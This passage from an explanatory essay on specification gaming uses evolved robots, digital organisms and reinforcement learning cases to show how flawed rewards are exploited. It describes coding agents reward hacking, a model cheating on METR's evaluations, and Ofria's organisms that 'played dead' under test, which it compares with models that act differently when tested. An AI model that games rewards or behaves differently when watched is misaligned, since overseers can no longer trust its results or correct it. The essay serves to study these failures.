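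More searching is therefore harmful when rare loopholes offer very large scores. Evolved exploits like Feldt's overflow and the Q\*bert bug are good evidence that such loopholes exist. The 2026 experiments with coding agents are more direct evidence for the third step, because reward hacking became more common the longer the agents searched. But they don't show that a more capable model would cheat more in the same number of steps.

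### Objections and replies

Sceptics can object that people selected these cases because they were striking. This is a serious problem for any claim about how often such cases occur. The studies of program repair and coding agents are better evidence for that. The objection is weaker against the first two steps, which need only a range of clear cases.

The stories also make exploits look easy to notice and fix, because they necessarily leave out those that nobody noticed. Most of GenProg's reported repairs were not genuine, for example, but it took another group's analysis to show this. Lehman acknowledges that exploits in simulation usually waste little more than the experimenter's time, and that researchers normally patch the fitness function and try again. But repeated patching is less acceptable when the system acts in the world, where the first failure may injure someone.

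A more technical objection is that developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, not evolution. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect a measure of error, then adjusts all the parameters together. Evolution makes random changes and selects using only the resulting scores. This difference affects which loopholes each method can find. If exploiting a bug improves the score only once a whole sequence of moves is right, the gradient provides no direction towards it, but a random mutation can occasionally produce the whole sequence at once.

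The reinforcement learning cases show that the problem doesn't depend on evolution. Reinforcement learning often uses gradients to adjust the controller, but it also tries varied actions and learns from the rewards, so it can find a bug much as evolution does. The cause is the faulty reward, which either method can exploit. Still, the two may not fail equally often or in the same ways. Lehman regarded it as an open question whether evolution raises different safety concerns from those of ordinary machine learning.

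Finally, none of the evolved episodes shows a system that has goals. A falling tower has no purpose, and Layzell's circuits had no representation of the computers whose signals they amplified. This doesn't weaken the argument about faulty measures, because a brake controller that tears an aircraft apart is dangerous whether or not it has a goal. But it does mean the episodes can't support the further claim that an AI system might hide its intentions or resist correction, which needs evidence from systems that can form plans.

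### Reward hacking and the measurement of current models

By 2026, reward hacking was common enough to interfere with measurements of what the best models could do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half the time a task that would take a skilled person an hour. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

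Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can only lower the estimate, but a factor of about 24 is surprisingly large. To see how this can happen, suppose a made-up model honestly completes 60% of 8-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks, and its success rate falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. It reaches 50% at about 14 hours. If cheating raises the two rates to 70% and 60%, it reaches 50% at 128 hours. The time horizon is about nine times longer, although the success rates rose by only 10 and 25 percentage points.

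As with Krčah's towers, cheating can spoil a single result and also make the measure of progress unreliable. However, the METR range does not measure how often the model cheated.

### The separate argument from human evolution

Safety researchers also argue from human evolution, not only from evolved robots and digital organisms. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered whether training might produce a system with a goal different from the one it was trained on. Humans are the usual analogy. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people pursue many other goals and often use contraception.

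This argument concerns what a system has learned to pursue, so it could apply even if the measure used in training were perfect. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for AI systems in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In specification gaming, by contrast, the system exploits a poorly chosen reward.

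Some evolved robots resemble the first of these. On the Sussex gantry, some controllers came to rely on other bright features of the room. They scored well when they approached the white paper, but chased spots of reflected light when they started elsewhere. The score was reasonable for the task, but from the original starting positions a controller could score well without distinguishing the paper from other bright features.

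In 2023, Quintin Pope objected to using the analogy with human evolution to predict that an AI system's abilities would suddenly leap ahead of its alignment. He argued that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up a brain, which then learned from a single lifetime of experience. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the model itself throughout training. Even if he is right, his objection does not weaken the evidence from evolved exploits such as Sims's towers and Layzell's radios, because that evidence does not depend on any comparison with the human brain.

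### Ofria's organisms and models that behave differently under test

Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating when they received the inputs used in his test, are the evolved case most often compared with deception. Krakovna's list describes them as having evolved to "recognize" the test and "play dead". The entry includes their second strategy, performing the rewarded tasks only some of the time, but leaves out Ofria's final fix, so a reader could easily conclude that he never solved the problem.

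Bostrom had imagined a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system pretends to have modest abilities so that people release it from isolation. The organisms behaved similarly but had no plan.

The comparison is fair when developers repeatedly use the same test to select models. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 18 misbehave everywhere and 2 misbehave only outside the test. If the company discards every model that misbehaves in the test, the share of bad models falls from 20% to 2 in 82, or 2.4%. The test can't detect the two that remain, and this can happen without any model intending to deceive.

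A bad model can also pass a test without recognising it. If it misbehaves at random in one response out of 1,000, it has about a 90% chance of answering 100 test questions without misbehaving. Ofria's second generation of cheats survived in a similar way.

The comparison is much weaker for a language model that recognizes a test it has never encountered. An organism could respond only to particular numbers, through a mutation that selection had preserved. A language model has learned from text that includes descriptions of tests, so it may notice that a request looks artificial even if no earlier models were selected for noticing. Researchers who want to know why it then behaves differently have to study the model itself, because the organisms' behavior doesn't explain it.

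Ofria's repairs are also harder to apply to language models. He could match the test inputs to the normal ones because he had written the rule that generated both, but nobody has such a rule for the requests people make of an AI system. His final solution, measuring replication during the run itself, corresponds to monitoring a model in use. Ofria could safely let an organism out-replicate its ancestors before deleting it, but a deployed model may cause harm before anyone removes it.
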